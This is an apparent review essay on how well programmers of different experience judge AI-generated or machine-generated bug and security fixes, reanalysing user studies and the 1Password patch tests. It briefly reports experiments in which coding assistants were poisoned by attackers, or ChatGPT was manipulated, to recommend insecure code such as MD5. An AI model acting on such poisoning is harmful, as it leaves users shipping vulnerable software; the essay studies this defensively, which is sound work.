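| `["ab", "ca"]` | `["ac", "ba"]` | `["ca", "ab"]` |

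The first input doesn't reveal the bug, because both words read the same backwards. To find it, a reviewer has to choose an input more like the second, work out the right answer, and either run the code or trace it by hand. Zi and colleagues supplied the inputs, so they measured how well students traced code but not how well they chose inputs. Only three of the 32 students reported making up examples, which suggests that students may be weak at choosing inputs.

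A fluent explanation can replace this checking. An explanation for the faulty file-path patch might say that it removes `../` to keep visitors inside the folder, and the diff would seem to confirm this. Someone who can't construct `../../secret.txt` has little other evidence for judging the patch.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) cites earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on AI recommendations even when the explanations were wrong. However, Li and colleagues' experiment gave no sign that code comments were more persuasive to novices.

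A novice may find it hard to reject a fix because, unlike an experienced engineer, who can often write a better one, they would be left with the original bug. Virk and Liu tested a related idea on marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience, who read plain-language explanations of data analyses that an AI had carried out with code. The first ten participants often missed serious flaws, despite repeated warnings that the AI made mistakes and a bonus for the best performers.

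Another 18 participants saw the analyses broken into steps, and in half of their tasks each step came with two alternatives. On four tasks, people who saw the alternatives found more flaws, but on three others they found fewer. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price within a range but tried only one price. Eight of nine people noticed this without the alternatives, but only four of nine did with them. Virk and Liu think many of the alternatives were too technical for their readers to judge. A student choosing between two code fixes could easily have the same problem.

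## Are experienced developers protected, or do they over-trust wrong fixes too?

Companies often count on senior staff to catch what AI tools get wrong. Jost and colleagues mention in their study of Gemini that Amazon brought in senior engineers after an outage to deal with problems from AI-assisted changes. Experienced developers have seen more bugs than beginners and find unfamiliar code easier to read. But they also read quickly, and may approve a fix because it resembles others that worked.

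In experiments, more experienced developers tend to finish with better code. But researchers who gave participants a wrong or poor patch found no sign that experience reduced the harm it did.

### More experience, slightly more secure code

The best recent evidence that experience protects developers is the Gemini study. Jost and colleagues compared 53 developers without AI, 53 with the free version of Gemini and 53 with the paid version. Participants had to complete a small Python website where users keep lists of links by writing the code for registering, logging in, and adding and deleting links. This took 144 minutes on average. The 138 working solutions earned a point for each of the five weaknesses they avoided.

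More experienced programmers scored higher, but the paper reports two different odds ratios for the effect, 1.43 and 1.23. According to the text, about five extra years of experience raised the chance of passing a check from 30% to 38%, which matches 1.43. The main table's 1.23 would raise it only to about 35%. The text and the table also differ on security experience, so the text may describe an earlier version of the statistical model.

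The 30% starting point is also odd, because the working solutions passed 41% of the checks on average. Applying the table's odds ratio to 41% gives about 46%. Five more years of programming would then add roughly a quarter of a point out of five.

The paper concludes that Gemini can't fully substitute for programming experience, but it doesn't show that experience mattered more with Gemini than without it. The regression has no interaction term, so it assumes experience had the same effect in all three groups. Experienced developers may write more secure code whether or not they are better at catching an AI's mistakes.

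Some participants described catching wrong fixes. Eleven Gemini users said they had the knowledge or experience to assess its suggestions, and one said they could test the code and take over when necessary. Jost and colleagues suggest that this checking might help explain the higher scores, but they had only the submitted code and survey answers, so they couldn't see who had checked what.

Experience also can't help much with a weakness that hardly anyone thinks about. In every group, at least 93% of the working solutions were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website sends requests as a logged-in user. Only four participants mentioned taking any measure against it.

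### Experts given a poor patch

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to fix up to five real bugs in open-source Java projects. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies and 23 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, most of them developers. For each bug, a participant saw either the name of the faulty method or one of two patches from early repair tools.

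In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019), both patches passed the tests. The researchers called one "high-quality" and the other "low-quality" based on how acceptable 85 developers and students had found them in an earlier survey. The high-quality patch was correct for only three of the five bugs, so the labels don't mean correct and wrong.

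Participants who saw only the method name submitted correct fixes 48% of the time. The rate was 71% with a high-quality patch and 33% with a low-quality one, but the drop from 48% to 33% was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Tao and colleagues took the 72 participants who had reported their Java experience and split them at the average of 4.4 years. The more experienced group submitted correct fixes 60% of the time with only the method name, 76% with a high-quality patch and 45% with a low-quality one. With a low-quality patch, they did about as well as less experienced participants who had only the method name (44%). The less experienced group gained more from a high-quality patch, reaching 74%.

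An interaction test found no sign that experience changed the effect of the patches (p = 0.55), but with 72 people spread over three conditions, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the Eiffel experiment, too, the experienced programmers did slightly worse with AI than without it, though the groups were tiny.

Experience helped overall. Each extra year of Java raised the odds of a correct fix by about 13%, and the engineers' odds were 2.8 times the students'. But participants were free to skip bugs. The students, who worked in supervised sessions, submitted 216 of a possible 220 patches, while the engineers, who worked online, submitted 68 of 140. If the engineers skipped the bugs they felt unsure about, that alone would make their success rate look better. Leaving a bug you don't understand to someone else is sensible in a real project, but it doesn't show that you can recognise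 a bad patch.

### Deceptive patches and forty students

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) came closer to measuring acceptance of wrong patches. Its 40 "developers" were all graduate or senior undergraduate students. They had programmed for a median of six years, but their median Java experience was 1.75 years.

Each participant tried to fix four bugs from real Java projects, with 30 minutes for each. One bug came without a suggestion. The others came with the project's own fix, a correct machine-generated patch, or a "deceptive" machine-generated patch that passed all the tests but was wrong. Participants didn't know which kind they had, but the researchers warned them that a patch can pass the tests without fixing the bug.

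| Suggestion | Correct patch | Overfitting patch | Failed the tests | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 40 participants, 27 submitted an overfitting patch after seeing a deceptive one. But they rated the deceptive patches lower than the correct machine-generated ones, with averages of 6.05 and 8.75 on a scale from 0 to 10. One participant wrote that the patch seemed to be treating symptoms. Some of the 27 may have submitted a patch they doubted because they had no better fix when time ran out.

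Others submitted patches for bugs they didn't understand. Of the 30 participants who did not show that they understood the bug after a deceptive suggestion, 23 used the suggestion. Almost the same proportion, 20 of 27, did so after a correct suggestion.

In Eladawy and colleagues' study, programming experience didn't significantly predict who submitted a correct patch, who was misled by a deceptive one, or whose ratings better distinguished correct patches from deceptive ones. They find this encouraging and suggest that novices may already be well equipped to tell good patches from bad. But two-thirds of the participants submitted a wrong patch, so the result could equally mean that neither novices nor experienced developers were well equipped to do this.

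The study was also too small to settle the question. With 40 participants, it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a correlation between experience and performance as large as the one in the Gemini study, which was 0.2. One participant also reported 41 years of programming, and a value that extreme can distort an analysis of so few people.

### Five patches, one of them correct

Cambronero and colleagues gave six doctoral students at MIT five patches for each of two bugs, one in the image library libtiff and one in PHP. Every patch passed the tests and changed the faulty line, but only one in each set was correct. Another six students saw only which line was faulty. The two groups submitted about the same number of correct fixes.

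The researchers had repeatedly told the students with patches that passing the tests did not guarantee a patch was correct. Even so, seven of their twelve submissions were unchanged copies of supplied patches, and few of those seven were the correct patch. The students spent about 21% of their time looking at the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the program.

Cambronero and colleagues counted a participant as an expert if they felt confident writing at least 25 of 42 C language features unaided. They didn't compare experts with non-experts, but the paper's list of participants allows a small comparison. In a short version of the study, with 20 to 25 minutes per bug, both students who saw patches were experts by this definition. All four of their submissions used a supplied patch, one with a small change. The only students to write their own fixes were in the longer version,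 with 40 minutes per bug.

These two people were confident C programmers who knew that the patches could be wrong, yet they still relied on them when time was short. A sample of two can't show much about experts in general.

### Do comments persuade experts?

Li and colleagues found that comments increased the adoption of AI-generated code regardless of the programmer's expertise, but the measurements don't establish that experts are no harder to persuade than novices.

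The researchers measured similarity to ChatGPT's solution by counting identical lines and comparing code structure while ignoring variable names. They calculated each as a share of the participant's code and of ChatGPT's, then combined the four figures into one score.

This score can be high because a participant copied the solution, learned from it, or had already written something similar. The puzzles had few sensible solutions, so a skilled programmer could easily write much the same code independently. All of ChatGPT's code was correct, so adopting it was never a mistake.

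The estimates are also imprecise. Comments raised the similarity score by 0.336, and this effect changed by an estimated −0.015 with greater expertise. But the 95% confidence interval for that change, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.32 to 0.29. If the expertise score is in standard deviations, as is usual with this method, the effect of comments on programmers one standard deviation above the average could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice the average effect.

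The pilot runs are better evidence of over-reliance, because many participants copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question. Li and colleagues therefore made everyone in the main experiment attempt the puzzle alone first, but few reviewers attempt their own fix before they look at a patch.

### What is known about professionals?

Researchers have seldom tested professionals with wrong fixes. Eladawy and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found fewer than 7% of papers on automated repair included any evaluation with users. Jost and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment in which 30 professionals used coding assistants, some of which attackers had poisoned to suggest insecure code. Those with a poisoned assistant were more likely to write insecure code, so being professionals didn't fully protect them.

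A more recent experiment measured judgement directly, though on assertions instead of fixes. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, half with a correct assertion and half with a wrong one. The programmers varied in profession and experience.

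In one of the paper's examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The generated assertion compares pairs of numbers only where `i != j`. Because `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves rather than their positions in the list, the assertion skips pairs of equal numbers. For the list `[2.0, 2.0]` and a threshold of 0.5, the function should return true, but the assertion would wrongly raise an error. Experienced programmers have written `i != j` many times to avoid comparing an item with itself, which may make it easier for them to miss the mistake.

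Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the wrong ones accurately. In the terms used for patches, they rejected 49% of the wrong items and 26% of the correct ones:

$$d' = z(0.49) - z(0.26) \approx 0.62 \qquad\qquad c \approx +0.33$$

As a group, the participants were only modestly good at telling wrong assertions from correct ones, and they leaned towards accepting them. They didn't have to write a fix, so running out of time to write a better one can't explain this. The result may not carry over to patches in large projects, because an assertion is one line and participants could compare it with the function, while a patch may depend on code that the reviewer hasn't seen.

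Other new work on professionals relies on self-reports. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of practitioners, 89.8% said they always or often verify AI-generated code. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a planned study of professionals' perceptions and practices. Self-reports can show what professionals say they check, but not how often they miss errors.

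### Did the studies measure different things?

The findings conflict partly because the studies asked their participants to do different things.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, mostly freelance or industrial | Security of finished code | More experience, slightly better scores |
| Tao and colleagues | 95 students, engineers and crowdworkers | Correctness of submitted fix | Better overall, with no sign of less harm from poor patches |
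| Eladawy and colleagues | 40 students | Correctness of submitted fix, ratings of suggestions | No significant relation |
| Cambronero and colleagues | 12 doctoral students | Fix submitted, use of supplied patches | Not compared |
| Li and colleagues | 173 programmers, many of them students | Similarity to correct AI code | No significant relation |

Experienced developers do better when researchers measure finished code, but not when they measure how people respond to a particular suggestion. Tao and colleagues' study is the most useful here because it found both results with the same people fixing the same bugs. Those with more experience did better overall, but the poor patches seemed to hinder them too.

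These findings are compatible, because an experienced developer may start from a higher level and lose just as much to a bad suggestion. A manager choosing someone to write a fix would still prefer that developer, but their advantage in writing fixes is weaker grounds for expecting them to catch a wrong one in review. The main reason the findings seem to conflict is probably that they measure different outcomes, although the interaction tests are too weak to prove that experienced and inexperienced developers lose equally.

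### Is it experience, or the habit of checking?

Years of programming may matter mainly because they teach people to check code. If so, a developer who has worked for fifteen years but reviewed little code might do no better than a careful student.

The experiments may have hidden such an effect by making everyone careful. Tao and colleagues required participants to justify their fixes and told them that more tests were being held back. Eladawy and colleagues warned participants about passing tests, and Li and colleagues had them try the puzzle first. These measures gave novices some of the caution that experience is supposed to provide. Ordinary reviews don't include them, so experience could matter more there.

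This can't be the full explanation, because Jost and colleagues told all their participants to pay attention to security, and the more experienced ones still scored slightly higher. In Tao and colleagues' study, participants with more Java experience also did better despite the precautions.

Not all professionals check AI-generated code carefully, either. In the practitioner survey, 78.1% relied on manual review to verify it, but only 46.0% relied on automated tests. One interviewee admitted to occasionally submitting AI-generated code without adequate review. Another had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could verify what the program did but not the code underneath, which put them in much the same position as a novice despite their general experience.

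To separate the effect of experience from the effect of checking, researchers would have to record what reviewers do, such as whether they open a related function or try an input of their own. If experienced and inexperienced reviewers who took the same steps caught the same share of wrong patches, detection would depend on those steps rather than on experience itself.

### Were there too few senior developers?

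If everyone in a sample has similar experience, experience can't explain much of the difference between them. Let r be the correlation between experience and performance among all developers, and u the spread of experience in the sample divided by the spread among all developers. The correlation in the sample is then

$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Sjøberg and Bergersen found a correlation of 0.30, which would fall to about 0.16 in a sample with half the normal spread. A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting the larger correlation and about 320 for the same chance of detecting the smaller one.

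Half of Li and colleagues' 173 participants had between two and five years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about engineers with twenty years. In Tao and colleagues' study, an "expert" could have as little as five years of Java experience.

But the narrow range of experience doesn't explain why the studies disagree. The Gemini study found a benefit although its median participant had only five years of experience, one year less than in Eladawy and colleagues' study. Its spread of years was similar to that in Li and colleagues' study. The Gemini study differed from Eladawy and colleagues' far more in sample size and outcome than in years of experience. Because all of these studies lack senior developers, none shows how people with long careers respond to wrong patches.

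### Better at telling, or just more cautious?

Experienced developers might reject more wrong patches only because they reject more patches altogether. Eladawy and colleagues report that developers at Facebook judged only 48% of the patches from SapFix, the company's repair tool, to be correct, and manually changed half of those. These developers did not trust the tool blindly, but without an independent check of the patches, we can't tell how many of the rejected ones were correct.

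Many programmers distrust a patch that removes a bug by removing code. This rule of thumb can make them more cautious without making them more accurate. In Tao and colleagues' study, one low-quality patch emptied a loop, and participants who saw it did no worse than those who saw only the method name, perhaps because the patch looked too simple. In Cambronero and colleagues' study, each of the two sets of patches included one that disabled a branch by making its condition always false. This was wrong for libtiff but correct for PHP. Participants spent only about 3% of their time on these patches, so their distrust, which was justified for libtiff, also led them to neglect the correct fix for PHP.

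On this explanation, experience may make reviewers more cautious without making them better at telling correct suggestions from deceptive ones. Eladawy and colleagues come nearest to testing it, because each of their participants rated both kinds of suggestion. A larger gap between a person's two ratings means better discrimination, while lower ratings for both mean more caution. The more experienced participants didn't have a significantly larger gap, but the paper doesn't report whether they gave lower ratings overall. The explanation therefore remains possible, but the study tested only the part about discrimination, and only on students.

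## Do security specialists catch bad security fixes that others miss?

Security specialists probably catch some bad fixes that other reviewers miss, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives specialists and general developers the same AI-written vulnerability fixes to review. Researchers have asked students to judge machine-generated security patches, and general developers to look for vulnerabilities in ordinary code. The case for specialists therefore depends on why other reviewers miss bad fixes, and whether specialists would miss them for the same reasons.

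### Students judging security patches

Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2022), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, published the hypotheses and design of the experiment closest to this question before running it, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results. Eighty computer science master's students in Amsterdam took part, and 72 gave valid submissions.

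The researchers ran seven repair tools on 79 real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. Six of the tools repair bugs in general, and the seventh, SeqTrans, specialises in vulnerabilities. The tools produced patches that passed the tests for only 14 of the vulnerabilities, and the researchers chose seven of those 14.

The students had 90 minutes of training on common vulnerabilities and, a week later, an introduction to repair tools. In the three-hour experiment, their code editor marked the faulty line and showed up to five patches for it. The students knew the patches passed all the tests. They rated each one correct, partially correct or wrong, then chose one to adopt.

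In this study, a partially correct patch removes the vulnerability but may introduce other functional errors. One example is the file-path patch that rejects any request containing two dots in a row. A wrong patch passes the tests, including one that demonstrates the vulnerability, but drastically changes how the program behaves.

Few of the students had much security experience; 58% had never looked for vulnerabilities before, and 77% had no experience of security testing. But they had less to do than an ordinary reviewer, because the editor had already shown them where the vulnerability was.

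### Cautious, but poor at telling patches apart

The students rated 43.33% of the wrong patches as wrong and 24.32% of the correct patches as correct. The researchers had predicted that wrong patches would be easier to identify and took the result as a sign that code review might work well.

This comparison can't support that conclusion. If the students had ignored the patches and labelled 43% of them wrong and 24% correct at random, they would have produced almost exactly the same two figures. The difference between the figures only shows that students used the label "wrong" more often than "correct".

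A better test is whether they used the same label more often for one kind of patch than for the other. They rated 24.32% of the correct patches as correct, but only 10.89% of the wrong ones. If any other rating counts as a rejection, they rejected 89.11% of the wrong patches and 75.68% of the correct ones:

$$d' = z(0.8911) - z(0.7568) \approx 0.54 \qquad\qquad c \approx -0.96$$

The students could tell the patches apart, but not well. Given one wrong and one correct patch, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.54 would pick the correct one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The group averages may slightly understate how well a typical student did because they pool students with different thresholds.

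The strongly negative c means that the students were reluctant to call anything correct, though some of this comes from counting "partially correct" as a rejection. Even so, the programmers who judged assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment had a similar d′ (0.62) but leaned towards acceptance.

The researchers predicted that students would rate partially correct patches as correct just as often as fully correct ones, but students rated the partially correct patches as correct only about 7% of the time. They may have found it easier to see that a patch broke something than to see that it left an attack open, although the experiment didn't test this.

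Their comments explain some of the ratings. Three patches for one vulnerability were correct because they removed a loop that served no purpose. One student recognised that the loop was useless, but another rejected the patches because removing code didn't seem like a good idea, much like the MIT students who passed over the correct fix for PHP.

A third student, looking at a different vulnerability, noticed that a patch checked for a missing or empty session identifier but not for illegal characters in it. A security reviewer ought to think this way, starting from what an attacker might send.

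### Did the order of the patches matter?

The students had to adopt one patch for each vulnerability, even if they thought all of them were bad. Their ratings are therefore better evidence than their adoptions of how often they would let a wrong patch into a project.

The researchers also checked whether students simply took one of the first patches they saw. They used the ratings to estimate how often students would have chosen the patch at each position in the list if they had adopted the first one that looked correct to them.

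| Position in the list | Times adopted | Times expected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 104 | 132 |
| Second | 143 | 111 |
| Third | 115 | 114 |
| Fourth | 66 | 91 |
| Fifth | 78 | 58 |

The two columns differ by more than chance would explain. The researchers suggest that students may favour earlier patches, but the figures don't fit this well. Students adopted the first patch less often than expected and the fifth more often, and they adopted one of the first three 362 times, against an expected 357. Each vulnerability's patches also came in a set order, so position and quality varied together. The order may have mattered, or the estimate of how students choose may have been wrong.

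### What happens when a tool is called a security tool?

In the first phase, the researchers described all seven tools as general-purpose. They then told one group of students which patches came from the security tool. They told the other group, falsely, that a general-purpose tool's patches came from a security tool. Both groups could then change their choices.

Both groups adopted more of the patches attributed to the security tool. The true label was not much more useful than the false one, because SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. Students who were told the truth switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times, and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times.

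The researchers attribute this to authority bias, the tendency to believe an authority without checking what it says. Students might also have switched because they had a second chance to think, but that alone should have improved their choices, not drawn them towards whichever tool had the label. No group reconsidered without a label, so the experiment can't show how many students would have changed their minds anyway.

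A more serious difficulty is that the experimenters taught the course and announced the label just before they invited students to revise their answers. Some students may have taken this as a hint from their teachers, so any revisions may reflect the teachers' authority rather than the label's.

Students who heard the false label switched at a somewhat higher rate than the others, but the statistical test was inconclusive, so it isn't clear whether students could tell a real security tool's patches from patches falsely attributed to one.

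The experiment included no specialists, so their response to the label is unknown. They might ignore it and judge the patch on its merits, or they might defer to a security tool more than students would because its methods look familiar.

### Most reviewers don't look for vulnerabilities unless asked

A patch labeled as a vulnerability fix prompts the reviewer to think about security, whereas most code changes don't. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed developers about what they look for in review. Only nine mentioned security when asked an open question, but once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. Most respondents (84%) had at least three years of professional experience.

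*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether asking reviewers to focus on security changes what they find. In the study, 150 developers reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. When the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method so fast that attackers can try huge numbers of guesses.

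The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group had no security instruction. The other three were told to focus on security, and of these, one also had a general checklist of 22 items and another had a checklist of seven items chosen for this code.

| Group | People | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
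| Asked to focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that developers asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio. Across both vulnerabilities and all three instructed groups, the share found rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half.

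A one-sentence instruction therefore made a very large difference. But all the code in the experiment was vulnerable, so the results don't show how many extra false alarms the instruction might cause in sound code.

Neither checklist added a statistically significant gain, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful one. By a rough calculation from the published model, the tailored checklist could have cut the odds of finding MD5 by more than half or raised them fourfold.

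### Does general experience help?

More years of professional development or Java programming didn't significantly improve detection in Braz and colleagues' experiment. For the logged password, the estimated effect of one step up the professional experience scale was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 32% lower to 42% higher odds of detecting it.

The only background measure that predicted whether developers found the logged password was how much they said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code. But they answered this question after the researchers had shown them both vulnerabilities and asked whether they had found them. Developers who had just found one may have rated themselves as more careful than they otherwise would have.

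Braz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Each was a case of cross-site request forgery, cross-site scripting (where an attacker's code runs in another user's browser), or SQL injection (where an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input). None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate or effective.

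The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Like Ben in the earlier example, some may have looked good at finding vulnerabilities partly because they were more willing to report them. If specialists are also more willing to object, a study that counts only the faults they find will overstate their skill.

These studies don't show that security expertise is useless, because they mostly measured developers' general experience, and a person can program for fifteen years without having to think like an attacker.

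### Knowing about the particular flaw

When Braz and colleagues asked developers why they had found or missed a vulnerability, the answers often concerned whether they had seen it before. The only developer who found the logged password without a security instruction worked at a bank that sends warning emails about sensitive information in logs. Among the developers who missed MD5 without an instruction, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. One developer with a checklist noticed the algorithm but decided it was a good choice.

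A reminder to look for vulnerabilities directs reviewers' attention, but it can't help those who lack the knowledge to recognize one. In an earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues describe, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it after being warned that there was one, but 60 still couldn't.

Votipka observed experts and non-experts for a dissertation on how people discover vulnerabilities. Both groups followed the same process, but they differed in the variety of security experience that guided their searches. On this account, specialists know more places to look because they have seen more kinds of failure, not because they have a different method that other reviewers could copy from a checklist.

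Braz and colleagues consulted two security engineers, one with five years of professional security experience and the other with two, while designing their experiment. Both engineers found both vulnerabilities. Only 46% of the ordinary developers asked to focus on security found the logged password, so the chance that two developers from that group would both find both vulnerabilities is at most about one in five. This suggests that specialists do better, but a perfect score from two people is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. The researchers also chose these two engineers for their expertise, not as a sample of the profession.

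### One engineer who caught an authorisation flaw

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini. The engineers could build a new feature, start a project or debug existing code. None of them asked for secure code in their first prompt, even those who had just discussed security risks in the interview. Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned.

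One task was to build the part of a website that lets users update their profiles. Each request contained a user number, a display name and a short biography. Gemini's code used the number in the request to decide whose profile to change, so anyone could edit someone else's profile by changing the number. The safe approach is to get the number from the user's login session, which the user can't rewrite.

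The engineer immediately saw that the code lacked this check. She had about 1.5 years of professional experience according to the paper's text, or two years according to its table of participants. Engineers with more experience missed important security problems.

The code followed the task description, which put the user number in the request. A test that updated a profile and checked the result would have passed. To find the flaw, the reviewer had to consider who might send the request.

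The second engineer, who had three years of experience, asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. The reply described the risk of someone flooding the service with requests, which the engineer admitted he hadn't thought of. He found the problem by asking for another check, so his success reflects his habits more than his knowledge.

One of the other participants kept up with security through blogs and capture-the-flag hacking competitions. He could name several kinds of vulnerability that he would recognise in AI output, but he was among the 12 who caught no unmentioned problem.

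These cases can't establish detection rates, because only six participants tried the profile task and Gemini may not have written the same flaw for all of them. The participants had between one and five years of experience, and none was a security specialist. Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience didn't reliably predict security performance, but with only two successes among 14 people, they were unlikely to find a reliable relation even if there was one. The sessions do show that a relatively junior engineer can notice a serious flaw that more experienced colleagues might not look for.

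### Testing fixes with hidden attacks

A study of security fixes needs a better measure than the tests participants can see. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which developers repair vulnerable Python programs with and without a language model. The developers can run the visible tests as often as they like, but when they submit a fix, the system also runs hidden security tests, called Ghost Tests, which try other ways of exploiting the same weakness.

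The patch that deletes `../` once could pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Biolo and colleagues call such a patch a fake fix. They check beforehand that a correct patch passes each set of hidden tests and that the original program fails it.

The researchers expect a language model to make repairs faster but produce more fake fixes. Their hypothesis follows earlier work such as Perry's, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but rated it as more secure.

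In a trial of the procedure, eight PhD students each had four programs to repair. They used GPT-4o mini for half of the 32 submissions and not for the other half.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed all the security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

Both fake fixes came from people working without AI, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. If the two were distributed at random among the 32 submissions, both would come from the group without AI about a quarter of the time, so this result is little evidence that AI prevents fake fixes. Biolo and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they have kept their hypothesis for the main study.

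The pilot participants said they didn't understand the databases and vulnerabilities well and trusted the model's output with little checking. Even so, their AI-assisted submissions contained no fake fixes. The model may have been right often enough on these few tasks that their lack of checking didn't matter, since accepting a correct fix unchecked earns the same score as verifying it.

The study also defines and scores fake fixes inconsistently. The text defines a fake fix as a patch that passes the visible tests, but the scoring formula counts any patch that passes the visible functional tests and fails any security test, including a visible one. The formula could therefore count people who knowingly submitted an unfinished patch as time ran out together with people who wrongly believed their patch worked. To study detection, the researchers would need to separate these groups.

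The main study is meant to include 60 freelance developers, and its results don't appear to have been published yet. The results will provide little evidence about specialists because Biolo and colleagues are deliberately recruiting general developers. The researchers plan to divide participants by experience only when they analyse how helpful people found the AI. They will use self-ratings to do this, counting the top half of the sample as experienced. They don't plan to test whether security experience reduces the number of fake fixes.

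### What would a specialist add?

In an ordinary review, a specialist's biggest advantage may be that nobody has to tell them to think about security. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who weren't told to do so made only 12% of the possible detections. The specialist's advantage should matter most when an AI's fix for an ordinary bug introduces a vulnerability, because neither the description nor the tests would mention security.

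Specialists' advantage should be smaller when the patch is for a known vulnerability, because every reviewer already knows from the description what to worry about. Specialists would still know more about how an attacker would get around the fix. The Amsterdam students had training, knew that each program was vulnerable and could see the faulty line, but they still had trouble telling correct patches from wrong ones. They may have lacked security knowledge or not understood the programs well enough, and a specialist would bring only the security knowledge.

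A patch might try to prevent path traversal by deleting `../` once. A general developer who knows the patch's purpose might repeat the original attack, see it fail and approve the patch. A security specialist would be more likely to try variants that get around it. But the specialist might still approve a stricter patch that rejects all double dots, if they didn't know that some of the site's own links contained them.

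Detection may work differently when the insecure choice comes from an AI. Biolo and colleagues cite an experiment with 76 people in which researchers manipulated ChatGPT to recommend MD5, and report that neither warnings nor prompts overcame people's over-reliance on its advice. Bappy and colleagues describe the same experiment more favourably, saying that security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. Both descriptions can be true if the measures helped some people but left many others relying on the bad advice. Many people may find it harder to reject MD5 when ChatGPT has just recommended it than when they find it in a stranger's code.

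To test specialists properly, researchers would have to give them and general developers the same set of correct, partially correct and wrong fixes, some for known vulnerabilities and some for ordinary bugs. They would ask half of each group to focus on security. This instruction should close most of the gap between the groups if specialists do better mainly because they think about security unprompted, but the gap should remain if it's mainly because they know more attacks.

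## Which kinds of wrong fixes get past reviewers?

An uncommon kind of error can account for most of the wrong fixes that get past reviewers if it is harder to spot than the common kinds. Suppose that 80 of 100 wrong patches break an obvious feature and the other 20 mishandle a rare input. If reviewers catch 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second, they miss 4 of the first and 12 of the second, so three-quarters of the wrong patches that get merged mishandle a rare input.

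Researchers have counted the errors in thousands of machine-generated patches, but they have seldom recorded which of those errors people notice.

### What models get wrong in security fixes

In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published tests of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The tests included only serious vulnerabilities whose official fixes had changed several files, functions or code paths, so the results apply to hard repairs and may not carry over to one-line ones.

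Each model produced 540 patches for each vulnerability, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the bug. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which the model had searched for the official fix, which left 6,080. The first two shares below come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), and the third comes from Underhill's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026).

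| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, no other harmful change | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, but other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability not fixed | 49.3% |
| New vulnerability added, whether or not the old one was fixed | 4.6% |

The last figure is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%. Underhill gives only 2.2% for patches that introduced a new way to attack the program. 1Password divides patches with a new vulnerability into two categories by whether the old one remains, so the 2.2% probably covers just one of them.

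The two models under test each graded every patch, using a fresh session for the patches they had written themselves, and the researchers averaged the two grades. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that cites the paper section by section, the automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

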